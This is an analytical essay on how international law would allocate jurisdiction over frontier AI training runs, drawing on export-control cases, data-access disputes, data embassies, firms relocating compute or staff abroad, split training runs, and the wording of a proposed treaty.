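If Britain ordered one of its companies to stop training AI models in Abu Dhabi and the UAE ordered it to continue, each government would have a recognized basis for its order, and no general rule of international law would give either priority. Nationality jurisdiction covers what a company does abroad, nearly always on another state's territory, so it often overlaps with that state's territorial jurisdiction. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) protested American controls but accepted that such overlap can be lawful.

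Most overlaps cause no trouble because the company can obey both governments unless one requires what the other prohibits. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that American competition law should not apply to conduct that British law allowed. The US Supreme Court's majority saw no true conflict, since British law did not require what American law prohibited. By that reasoning, if one state forbids a company to train a model and another merely permits it, the company can satisfy both by not training the model. Four dissenting justices thought the majority gave too little weight to Britain's own detailed rules for the London market.

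### Trailers for China

In December 1964 Fruehauf France agreed to supply trailer equipment to Berliet, France's largest truck maker. Its American parent, the Fruehauf Corporation, owned two-thirds of Fruehauf France and controlled five of its eight board seats. In January 1965 the US Treasury learned that the trucks were going to China, which was under an American embargo, and ordered the Fruehauf Corporation to have the contract suspended. According to *Extraterritoriality of Export Controls* (Rizor, 1989), Berliet refused to cancel and threatened to claim damages, which could have ruined Fruehauf France and eliminated more than 600 jobs.

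The three French directors sued, and a commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract. The Paris court of appeal upheld the decision. It applied a French doctrine that lets a court overturn a board's decision if it harms the company, and found that the American majority had acted only to avoid personal liability at home. It did not rule on how far American jurisdiction extended. China received the trucks, and the Treasury declined to punish the parent, reasoning that the parent had not controlled the subsidiary at the time.

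An Emirati court could probably appoint an administrator to run a British lab's Gulf subsidiary, as a French court did with Fruehauf's French subsidiary. But the administrator might struggle to continue a training run if everyone who understood it was in London, whereas Fruehauf's workers in France already knew how to build trailers.

### The Siberian pipeline

The best-known clash began after Poland's military government declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to it. On 18 June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using licensed American technology, even for contracts they had already signed. His main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe.

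Dresser France was the only main European supplier with an American owner. Others, such as John Brown in Britain and AEG-Kanis in West Germany, depended on designs and rotor blades from General Electric. AEG-Kanis's contract was worth $265 million, and its troubled parent might have gone bankrupt without it, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

The European Communities cited *Barcelona Traction* to argue that a subsidiary incorporated in Europe was European. They also argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and they rejected the protective principle as a basis for the rules because the United States had justified them by foreign policy rather than national security. A state that banned frontier training as a danger to itself would have a stronger claim under that principle.

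European governments then issued their own orders. Britain's trade secretary used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to declare the American rules damaging to British trade, and on 2 August ordered four companies to deliver. France requisitioned the equipment. Italy and West Germany lacked similar laws but encouraged their companies to ignore the American rules. A British minister had warned in July that companies re-exporting American parts would be "at risk", according to Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament's debates. All the companies that faced both sets of orders nevertheless defied the American one.

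The United States responded by cutting off their supplies. Its first order against a French company barred all American products, services and technology, but Reagan soon softened the sanctions to avoid a serious breach with his allies, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban*. Dresser France also lost access to a Pittsburgh computer database it used in its work, an early example of a home state stopping a foreign operation over a network.

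On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions, saying in a radio address that they were no longer needed because the allies had agreed to stronger measures (Reagan Library, 1982). Rizor is unconvinced, finding that European behavior stayed basically the same and that the Soviet Union conceded nothing. One estimate put the cost of the June rules to the United States at $850 million, the equivalent of 25,000 jobs.

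The pipeline dispute is good evidence that a home state will struggle to stop work abroad when several host governments resist together. It is weaker evidence about how much power a home state has, since the factories and many of the finished parts were already in Europe, and the United States gave up after less than five months, partly because it valued the alliance. If it had maintained the supply ban for years, companies that depended on American technology might have had to give in.

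### The Sensor judgment

The dispute led to one court ruling on American jurisdiction, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver them, arguing that the American embargo excused it.

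On 17 September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. Sensor was Dutch because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States recognized incorporation as the test of a company's nationality. The nationality principle therefore did not support the American order. The protective principle and the effects doctrine did not support it either, since deliveries to the Soviet Union had no direct effect inside the United States.

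A lower court in the host state made this decision in summary proceedings, so it carries limited weight elsewhere. But it shows that a British ban might not excuse a Gulf subsidiary from a contract to train a model for an Emirati customer.

### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey a particular foreign law. A British act of 1980 lets ministers forbid compliance with such laws, and an EU regulation of 1996 automatically forbids compliance with a list of American sanctions laws, originally on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The regulation also bars European courts from enforcing judgments based on the listed laws and lets companies sue to recover losses those laws cause them. A company can ask for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests.

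These statutes require what was previously only permitted, so a company can no longer satisfy both governments by doing nothing. The other government can still punish it. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to its list, but the French oil company Total still gave up a large Iranian gas project. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing, so losing access to them would have been far worse than losing the project.

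European courts also find it hard to determine why a company left. In a 2021 case about an Iranian bank and a German telephone company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may generally end a contract without giving reasons. If the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove otherwise. Even then, a court has to consider whether enforcing the EU's blocking regulation would cost the company too much.

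A Gulf government could pass a blocking statute against a British ban on frontier training. The statute might stop a data center from canceling a contract, but it could hardly make unwilling engineers in London design a good model. A developer with most of its money and staff in Britain would probably pay the Gulf penalty rather than break the British ban.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account information it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. The government argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from the United States without anyone entering Ireland. Microsoft replied that retrieving them would be an American search in Ireland, and that prosecutors should ask Ireland for help under a treaty.

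An appeals court ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. It held that Congress had not extended the 1986 statute behind the warrant to data abroad, and that the invasion of privacy would happen where the emails were stored. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it, because Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March. That law requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

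Prosecutors still need a warrant or another valid order. A provider can ask a court to cancel the order if the customer is not American and lives abroad, and if disclosure would risk breaking the law of a state that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The court weighs both governments' interests, the customer's connections to the United States and the penalties the provider might face. The European Communities had urged a similar approach in 1982. Britain's CLOUD Act agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024.

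### The European response

Under the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. In 2019 European data protection regulators concluded that a US CLOUD Act order alone would rarely justify handing over such data. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has also required cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data.

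These rules put legal pressure on the provider but do not remove American power over it. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

The European Commission's answer is to reduce the number of foreign providers. According to Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereignty requirements, with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. Less sensitive work could stay with American companies if the data remains in Europe. Huynh expects higher costs and a temporary loss of capability. Malaysia instead hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centers, which gives it a choice of suppliers but exposes it to both American and Chinese law.

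The EU has adopted much of the American method. Since 18 August 2026, its e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one member state order providers that serve EU customers to hand over data for criminal cases, wherever the data is stored. Europe's objection to the CLOUD Act is therefore unlikely to be a general objection to states obtaining data stored abroad.

### From handing over data to stopping a run

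The test of control would work well for a training ban. If a British company can start, pause or stop a run in Abu Dhabi from London, Britain can order the company to stop it without sending anyone to the Gulf. The same test could cover the run's logs and saved weights. A renouncing state would have to outlaw the training and give its regulator power to demand technical records. The CLOUD Act would not be enough, because it supports orders for communications and customer records under existing legal procedures, such as criminal warrants.

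A ban on training frontier models should also cause fewer true conflicts than a demand for data, because many states have privacy laws that forbid disclosure but few, if any, require a company to train such models. The company can obey its home state's ban without breaking local law unless the host state has passed a blocking statute or made a contract that its courts will enforce.

The comparison fails on timing. An order for emails usually works as long as the emails still exist, so Microsoft and the prosecutors had time to litigate for more than four years. A frontier run could be over in weeks or even hours, so the home state would need an order in force before the run started.

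Compliance is also harder to check. A prosecutor can see whether the emails have arrived, but a regulator who orders a run to stop has to find out whether the company's Gulf staff restarted it from a saved copy. Keeping a cluster idle may also require the cooperation of an operator that the home state cannot command, whereas disclosure requires only people who can reach the data.

### Data embassies

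A host state can prevent some conflicts by agreeing in advance not to interfere with a data center. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017). Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in emergencies such as a fire, and nobody may seize the equipment or data. Monaco opened a similar site there in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

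Estonia's site in Luxembourg remains under Luxembourg's jurisdiction, although Estonia is protected from enforcement inside the room. The agreement never substitutes Estonian law for Luxembourg's, and Luxembourg's law fills any gaps in the agreement. The Luxembourg government also told parliament that the site is not legally an embassy and that no individual receives immunity. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, claimed more than the agreement provides when he told Euronews (2019) that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction".

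Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would give foreign law a much larger role. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve a foreign government, whose staff and premises would have immunities. In an extended hub, a foreign operator would work under foreign law, and the operator's government would guarantee its compliance. A virtual hub would be open to ordinary customers, and the courts and authorities of each customer's country would have exclusive jurisdiction over that customer's content. Those authorities could also investigate and take enforcement action over the content, according to Al Tamimi & Company (2025). Under *Lotus*, a state needs the host's permission to enforce its law on the host's soil, and the draft law would apparently give some of that permission in advance.

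Consultation on the draft closed in May 2025, and Saudi Arabia does not seem to have adopted it. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as a draft not in force. DGA Group's July 2026 survey of new Saudi rules, *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, also omits it, though that is weak evidence. Neighboring Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies foreign law to some foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centers.

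### Could a renouncing host sign such a deal?

A state cannot cancel a promise to one group of states by making a different promise to someone else. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it also cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If Saudi Arabia renounced frontier training on its territory and then gave a foreign country exclusive authority over a cluster there, the cluster would still be on Saudi territory, so Saudi Arabia would still have to prevent frontier training at the cluster but would have given up the authority to do so.

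The Luxembourg agreement would cause no such problem. Its purpose is to host Estonian data and information systems, and Article 7 forbids any use incompatible with that purpose or with international law. Luxembourg could renounce frontier AI and keep the agreement, since the agreement plainly would not allow an Estonian training run. Luxembourg could not enter the server room to check, but it could measure the room's power supply, and backup servers use far less electricity than a frontier training run.

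A Saudi private hub for a foreign government's AI cluster would be much harder to defend. Saudi Arabia might be unable to inspect it, and would have agreed to that restriction.

The virtual hub is a less clear case. The draft defines customer content to include software and data, so the term would probably cover training code and model weights. Saudi Arabia could still act if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom "or any other state". That exception could apply to a frontier training run, but the customer would presumably deny the harm. A host state that renounces jurisdiction should name frontier training as a forbidden use instead of relying on such a general exception.

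Ending the arrangement would be too slow a remedy. The draft law's terms would continue to apply for at least 120 days after termination so that customers could move their data. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, about 400 times the illustrative limit. Estonia's agreement has a 24-month notice period. A renouncing state could sign a data embassy deal for AI computing only if it kept the right to count the chips, admit the agreement's inspectors and cut the power immediately.

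### Power on each side

The host and home state can do quite different things to a training run.

| Power | State | Effect on the run | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the electricity | Host | Stops it almost immediately | Developer may resume elsewhere from a saved copy |
| Enter, seize machines, detain staff | Host | Ends the site's use and preserves evidence | Data may be encrypted or already gone |
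| Fine the parent, freeze accounts, prosecute directors | Home | Makes the run expensive | Weak if the company keeps little at home |
| Bar staff and order the company to end remote access | Home | Removes the people who manage it | Local engineers may be able to continue |
| Withhold chips, parts, updates and licenses | Home, if it supplies them | Blocks repairs and expansion | Chips already installed keep working |

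Withholding staff and parts matters because large clusters break down often. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Most of the unplanned ones came from hardware faults. To use a similar cluster it had seized, a host state would need engineers to keep restarting the work and enough spare machines.

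The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, is a recent example of both kinds of power. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over important decisions at the company, because it feared that production and knowledge would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short. In November the Dutch suspended their order. They had clear legal power over a company on their soil, but China controlled a production step they could not quickly replace.

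The US government's chip export licenses give it comparable power over computing clusters in the Gulf. Enforcing a British order would depend almost entirely on whether the company's people, money and code were within reach of British authorities.

### If the host forbids the run

Suppose the UAE has renounced frontier training and the United States has not, and OpenAI starts a training run at the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI can obey both governments by stopping. The Emirati regulator orders it to stop and tells G42, which owns the site, to cut the power if OpenAI refuses.

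The UAE prevails in that contest within hours and keeps its promise, though OpenAI could continue in Texas from a saved copy of the weights.

The United States could punish the UAE by refusing licenses for the chips needed to complete the other four-fifths of Stargate UAE. Fear of losing those chips might stop the UAE from enforcing its ban, but it would not excuse the failure to act, since the UAE would still have the physical power to end the run.

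If the American government ordered OpenAI to carry out the run, perhaps for a defense program, the company would face a true conflict. The UAE could still cut the power. The United States would then have to decide, as in the *Fruehauf* case, whether to punish the company for failing to do what the host state had made impossible.

### If the home state forbids the run

Now suppose Britain has renounced frontier training but the UAE has not, and a British company rents part of the same campus. Britain orders the company to stop, and the company's engineers in London end the training run and revoke their colleagues' access. If the directors refuse, Britain can seek a court order, freeze the company's accounts and prosecute the directors. The UAE loses a customer, but no UAE law requires the company to train.

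Britain would probably win if most of the people, code and money were in London. The operator might demand that the company pay for the unused time, but that would not be a reason to continue.

The result could change if the company had set up an Emirati subsidiary with its own engineers, a copy of the weights and a contract with a local customer. An Emirati court could follow *Sensor* and order the subsidiary to perform the contract, or follow *Fruehauf* and put an administrator in charge. Britain could punish the parent for helping and forbid it to send more code, money or staff. But if the subsidiary did not need them, the run would continue until the UAE stopped it or the United States used its control over chips.

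## Can a lab escape by moving its headquarters, staff or chips?

A company that expects one government to stop its training run can look for a more permissive government, as the rocket company OTRAG did when it left Zaire for Libya. It can rent chips in another country, reincorporate there, or hire researchers who live abroad. Chinese AI companies have rented foreign chips on a large scale, mostly to get around American export controls, and one Chinese start-up moved its whole business to Singapore.

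### Moving the computing

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data for about 300 Nvidia servers that the engineers' employer had rented, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The engineers later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

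The employer had also changed the legal entity it worked through. In July 2024 it had used the same data center through a Singaporean subsidiary. After Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using their chips, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Under the incorporation rule the customer was now Malaysian, although the engineers and data came from China and the finished model went there.

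Larger companies were doing the same by November 2025. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report, describes Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, usually in data centers that non-Chinese companies own and operate. DeepSeek kept training in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American bans. Chinese rules on exporting private data also keep some work in the country, such as adapting a model to a local client's records. By August 2026, people in the industry were telling the Chinese business magazine Caijing that many companies had settled on training models abroad and running them in China.

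The table lists the best-documented sites. The last column gives the estimated time each would need to reach the illustrative limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. The first row assumes eight H100s per server.

| Site | Chinese user | Chips | Date | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Unnamed developer | About 300 servers | March 2025 | 12 days |
| Jakarta | INF Tech | 2,304 Blackwell chips | Installed by October 2025 | 5 days |
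| Malaysia | ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | Planned, March 2026 | 8 hours |
| Indonesia | ByteDance | More than 7,000 B200s | Under consideration, March 2026 | Under 2 days |

The Jakarta chips belong to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which bought them for about $100 million after a supplier had found it a customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. ByteDance's much larger cluster would formally belong to Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company with a holding structure in the Cayman Islands. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* puts the cluster's cost at around $2.5 billion. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, so it is unclear who was paying for the cluster.

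Most of these details come from unnamed sources, and some of the capacity is for serving customers. In July 2026, the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, made the more contested claim that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", and had broken American export rules (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Caijing replied in effect that renting foreign chips was not in itself illegal at the time, though hiding the real customer behind a shell company could be.

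These cases are good evidence that companies can move training abroad, but weaker evidence that their home states could not stop them. China had not forbidden its companies to train abroad. If it had, it could have punished ByteDance in Beijing, regardless of who owned the servers in Malaysia.

### How the hosts responded

The host governments mostly welcomed the business. Contracted data center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to research that Caijing quotes. Thailand approved a ByteDance infrastructure project worth $24.8 billion. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers went through the same checks in Indonesia. Huang and Lin report that Singapore took the position that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls but would not condone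 companies using their links with Singapore to evade them.

In June 2025 Malaysia said only that it was verifying the report about the hard drives, according to Fortune (2025). The next month it began requiring permits to export American AI chips, but this rule did not affect companies that rented the chips in Malaysia. By 12 November 2026 it was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

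Four days later the United States released its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centers should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially explained the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It was also preparing an advisory about US-blacklisted companies (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). The New York Times had reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor.

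Malaysia had a lot to lose, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Much of that investment depended on Chinese demand, but all the advanced Nvidia servers depended on American permission. A host in that position will probably side with the state that supplies its chips, and might be much less helpful to a renouncing state that supplied nothing.

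### Moving the company

In March 2025, Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, then led a $75 million investment in the company. That summer Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices and reincorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Press reports at the time said that about 40 of its 120 employees in China moved and most of the others lost their jobs.

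Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion at the end of December 2025. Under the incorporation rule, Meta was American and Manus was Singaporean, but Chinese regulators still investigated the deal. In April 2026, China's planning agency ordered the two companies to undo it on national security grounds.

Meta said that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it obeyed China's order to undo the deal. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that some users had created since the sale. Its three founders were back in charge by September (China Money Network, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations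 After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*, 2026). Its ownership was still unresolved, and the Chinese company Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

China did this without sending anyone into an office in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the authorities had summoned two of the founders to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country. Like the French officer in the *Lotus* case, the founders were on the territory of the government that wanted them. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

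The Manus case suggests that a home state can sometimes exercise power over a company that has already left, but China had unusual leverage. Britain would find it harder to make an American buyer give up a London start-up that had moved to Singapore, and its courts would probably not let ministers stop the founders from leaving the country during a business review. Beijing acted only when Manus was sold. It had apparently let the company leave a few months earlier, and it might have done nothing if Manus had stayed independent.

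Manus was also easy to move because it built its agent largely on other companies' models and had no big computing cluster to relocate. A frontier developer could change its registered office just as quickly, but it would still need somewhere to train its models.

### Moving the people

Many AI researchers already move between countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there.

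Researchers can also change employers without moving. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and announced its own office in the city. About six months later Meta hired all three. If Switzerland renounced frontier training, these changes of employer would not matter, because the researchers would still be working on Swiss territory.

An engineer who works remotely from Manchester, running a training job for a Singaporean company, would have to leave Britain to escape British territorial jurisdiction.

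A government could try to slow departures, but the methods are either weak or harsh. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using noncompete clauses of up to a year to keep some British staff from joining rivals. Those clauses protect the employer, which would waive them if it were moving its own team. Exit bans are more effective, but international human rights law protects the right to leave any country, with limited exceptions such as national security. Most renouncing states would probably have to let their researchers leave.

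Moving staff abroad takes longer than renting a server, because people need visas, homes and schools. But a lab may need to move only a few employees. If the Manus reports are right, moving a third of its China staff was enough to keep the product going.

### Splitting a run

A developer can also leave everyone where they are and divide the computing among several states. Suppose it wants to train a model with 100 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token:

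6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is three times the illustrative limit. If four states host equal shares, each has

3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 4 = 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP

on its territory, which is 25% below the limit. If each host counts only its own share, all four can report that no forbidden run took place. At 40% of peak speed, each share would take 1,000 H100s about 22 days.

Splitting works best for runs that are only slightly too large. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need at least 100 host countries, which is hardly practical. Richardson and colleagues found data center projects in only 123 countries outside the United States, many of them small.

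A developer could also move a model from one state to the next, training it further in each. The illustrative treaty restricts this by capping further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP. The first host could allow almost 10²⁴ FLOP, but each later host could add only a tenth as much, so reaching 3 × 10²⁴ would take about 20 more stages.

The sites in a split training run have to exchange results. At two bytes per weight, the 100-billion-weight model takes up 200 gigabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second link. With a batch of 16 million tokens, the four sites together would compute each training step in about six seconds. If they had to exchange everything after every step, they would spend more than 95% of their time waiting.

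Researchers have found ways to train a model across distant sites with less communication between them. Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo in 2023, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Sites that combined changes every 100 steps would compute for about ten minutes between exchanges and could send much of the data while training continued. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, cut the bandwidth needed by about a factor of 100 with similar results, on models with billions of weights. In 2026 Google DeepMind reported using another version to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits per second.

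Other groups have trained larger models over the ordinary internet. In March 2026 Covenant AI reported a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join or leave freely. By the same formula, the training used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost half the illustrative limit. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest such runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier ones, though they were growing faster.

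Epoch AI also concluded in 2025 that a well-funded company with dedicated fiber could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, and that the network would cost little compared with the data centers. Distance therefore seems a modest obstacle. Using many countries would add legal burdens, though, because the developer would need a contract, an operator and a power supply in each, and any of those governments could discover the run.

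### How much training would leave

Changing a registered office takes a few days and some legal fees. In shipping, where rules depend on registration alone, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, though most of the owners are elsewhere. Seabed miners can similarly choose a sponsoring state. If a home state's duty depended only on incorporation, a large share of the affected companies could probably avoid it within weeks.

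A large cluster is much harder to move. The first 200 megawatts of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi were still not running 17 months after the announcement. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia would need roughly 60 megawatts of power, not counting cooling.

How much training could escape the agreement therefore depends on the agreement's compute limit. The Malaysian cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in eight hours, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, closer to the scale of the largest models, would occupy it for more than ten months. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be easy to evade because thousands of rentable clusters are big enough. Very few sites outside the United States and China could host the largest runs, and the host governments would know about them.

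### What an agreement could do

The simplest way to handle a training run split across countries is to count the whole run against the limit. Each host country would treat its share as part of a forbidden run if the total across all countries exceeded the limit, so even a state hosting 1% would have to stop its share. The illustrative treaty is already close to this, since its limit and its reporting rule apply to a training run rather than a place. But the international agency would need a way to tell that four reports concerned the same model. Developers would have to give each run a single identifier and reveal who else was hosting it, which some would regard as a trade secret. Hosts would also have to rely on the developer's word about any share in countries outside the agreement.

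Counting also misses the large amount of computing that a developer can benefit from through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. Adding the original model's training to the developer's total would fix this, but it would also make many small models illegal because they had learned from a large one.

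An agreement could deal with shell companies by looking at who ultimately owns them, much as the American headquarters test does. This would have exposed the Kuala Lumpur entity. But data centers would have to check their customers, as they do under the November rule, and the test would not help against a company whose parent had really moved, as Manus's did.

Fixing a company's nationality at a set date would cover that case. The agreement could provide that any company doing frontier research in Britain on the day negotiations began would count as British for five years, wherever it later incorporated. American tax law has a similar rule for companies that moved abroad after 4 March 2003. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, the parent is generally taxed as American, unless the group does substantial business in its new country.

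The date would have to be earlier than the announcement. Chinese companies hurried to rent foreign chips in November 2026 because they expected tighter American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), and labs would leave just as quickly if they had warning. Investors would dislike a backward-looking rule because they would have bought into a company without knowing that it couldn't leave. The rule would also miss a new company that hired the old one's staff, and it would achieve little if no people or valuable assets remained in Britain.

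Members could also refuse to supply AI chips to non-Parties, but only if the United States took part. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with states outside the treaty, and every state eventually joined. Restricting chips would be the most powerful measure, but also the one with the greatest drawbacks. It would deprive hospitals and universities in non-member states of chips they wanted for harmless work, greatly reduce chipmakers' sales, and give the excluded states a strong reason to develop their own chips.

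### Whether there would be many havens

The optimistic view is that very few states could shelter a frontier lab, because so few companies make the chips. Events since the November rule support this view. Nvidia told its partners that it would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to an industry source quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Lenders also delayed loans to a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese customers. If one supplier's pause can have these effects in a region with gigawatts of capacity, a small state hoping to attract outlawed labs would struggle to get started.

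Pessimists can point to how quickly customers look elsewhere. Shortly before the rule, Moonshot was reportedly seeking Nvidia chips from European cloud companies, according to Hess (2026), *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Moonshot mainly wanted to run models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

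Chips also reach places where they are banned. Bloomberg obtained documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). With eight chips each, those servers could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month and a half. A supply ban also doesn't affect chips that are already installed, or Chinese chips. Yicai's sources expect Southeast Asian data centers to consider Chinese chips, even though these still need time to mature.

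The optimists are probably right about the largest runs, at least for the next few years, and the pessimists are probably right about runs near 10²⁴ FLOP. But the optimistic view assumes that the United States belongs to the agreement or is willing to enforce it. If the United States stays out, a lab leaving London can move to California instead of an obscure haven.

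## How would an AI agreement's wording settle these cases?

The only binding international treaty on AI, a Council of Europe framework convention opened for signature in September 2024, would settle none of these cases because it sets no limit on training. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the convention's risk provisions cover AI systems in general, and the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed it took on no duty aimed at general-purpose models. A ban on frontier training would need new wording, and most of the wording proposed so far comes from campaigners and researchers.

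### What "jurisdiction" could mean

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has produced the most detailed candidate texts for such an agreement. Two of its leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, the book behind an illustrative treaty that sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a fuller version for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

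The new version defines twenty terms but, like the earlier one, doesn't define "jurisdiction". Each Party promises not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limit. Suppose a British company rents a cluster in Saudi Arabia, and Britain has joined the agreement but Saudi Arabia has not. If "jurisdiction" means the places a state governs, Britain doesn't have to restrict the company's training there. If it means everyone a state's law can reach, Britain must keep the company within the limit.

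Some of the wording favors the broader meaning. Article I obliges Parties to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", and "jurisdictions" would add little if it meant only territory. The article on inspections places the duty to open a suspected site on "the nation in which the site is present", so the drafters referred to location plainly when they meant it. The agreement's purpose also supports the broader meaning, since the drafters believe a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

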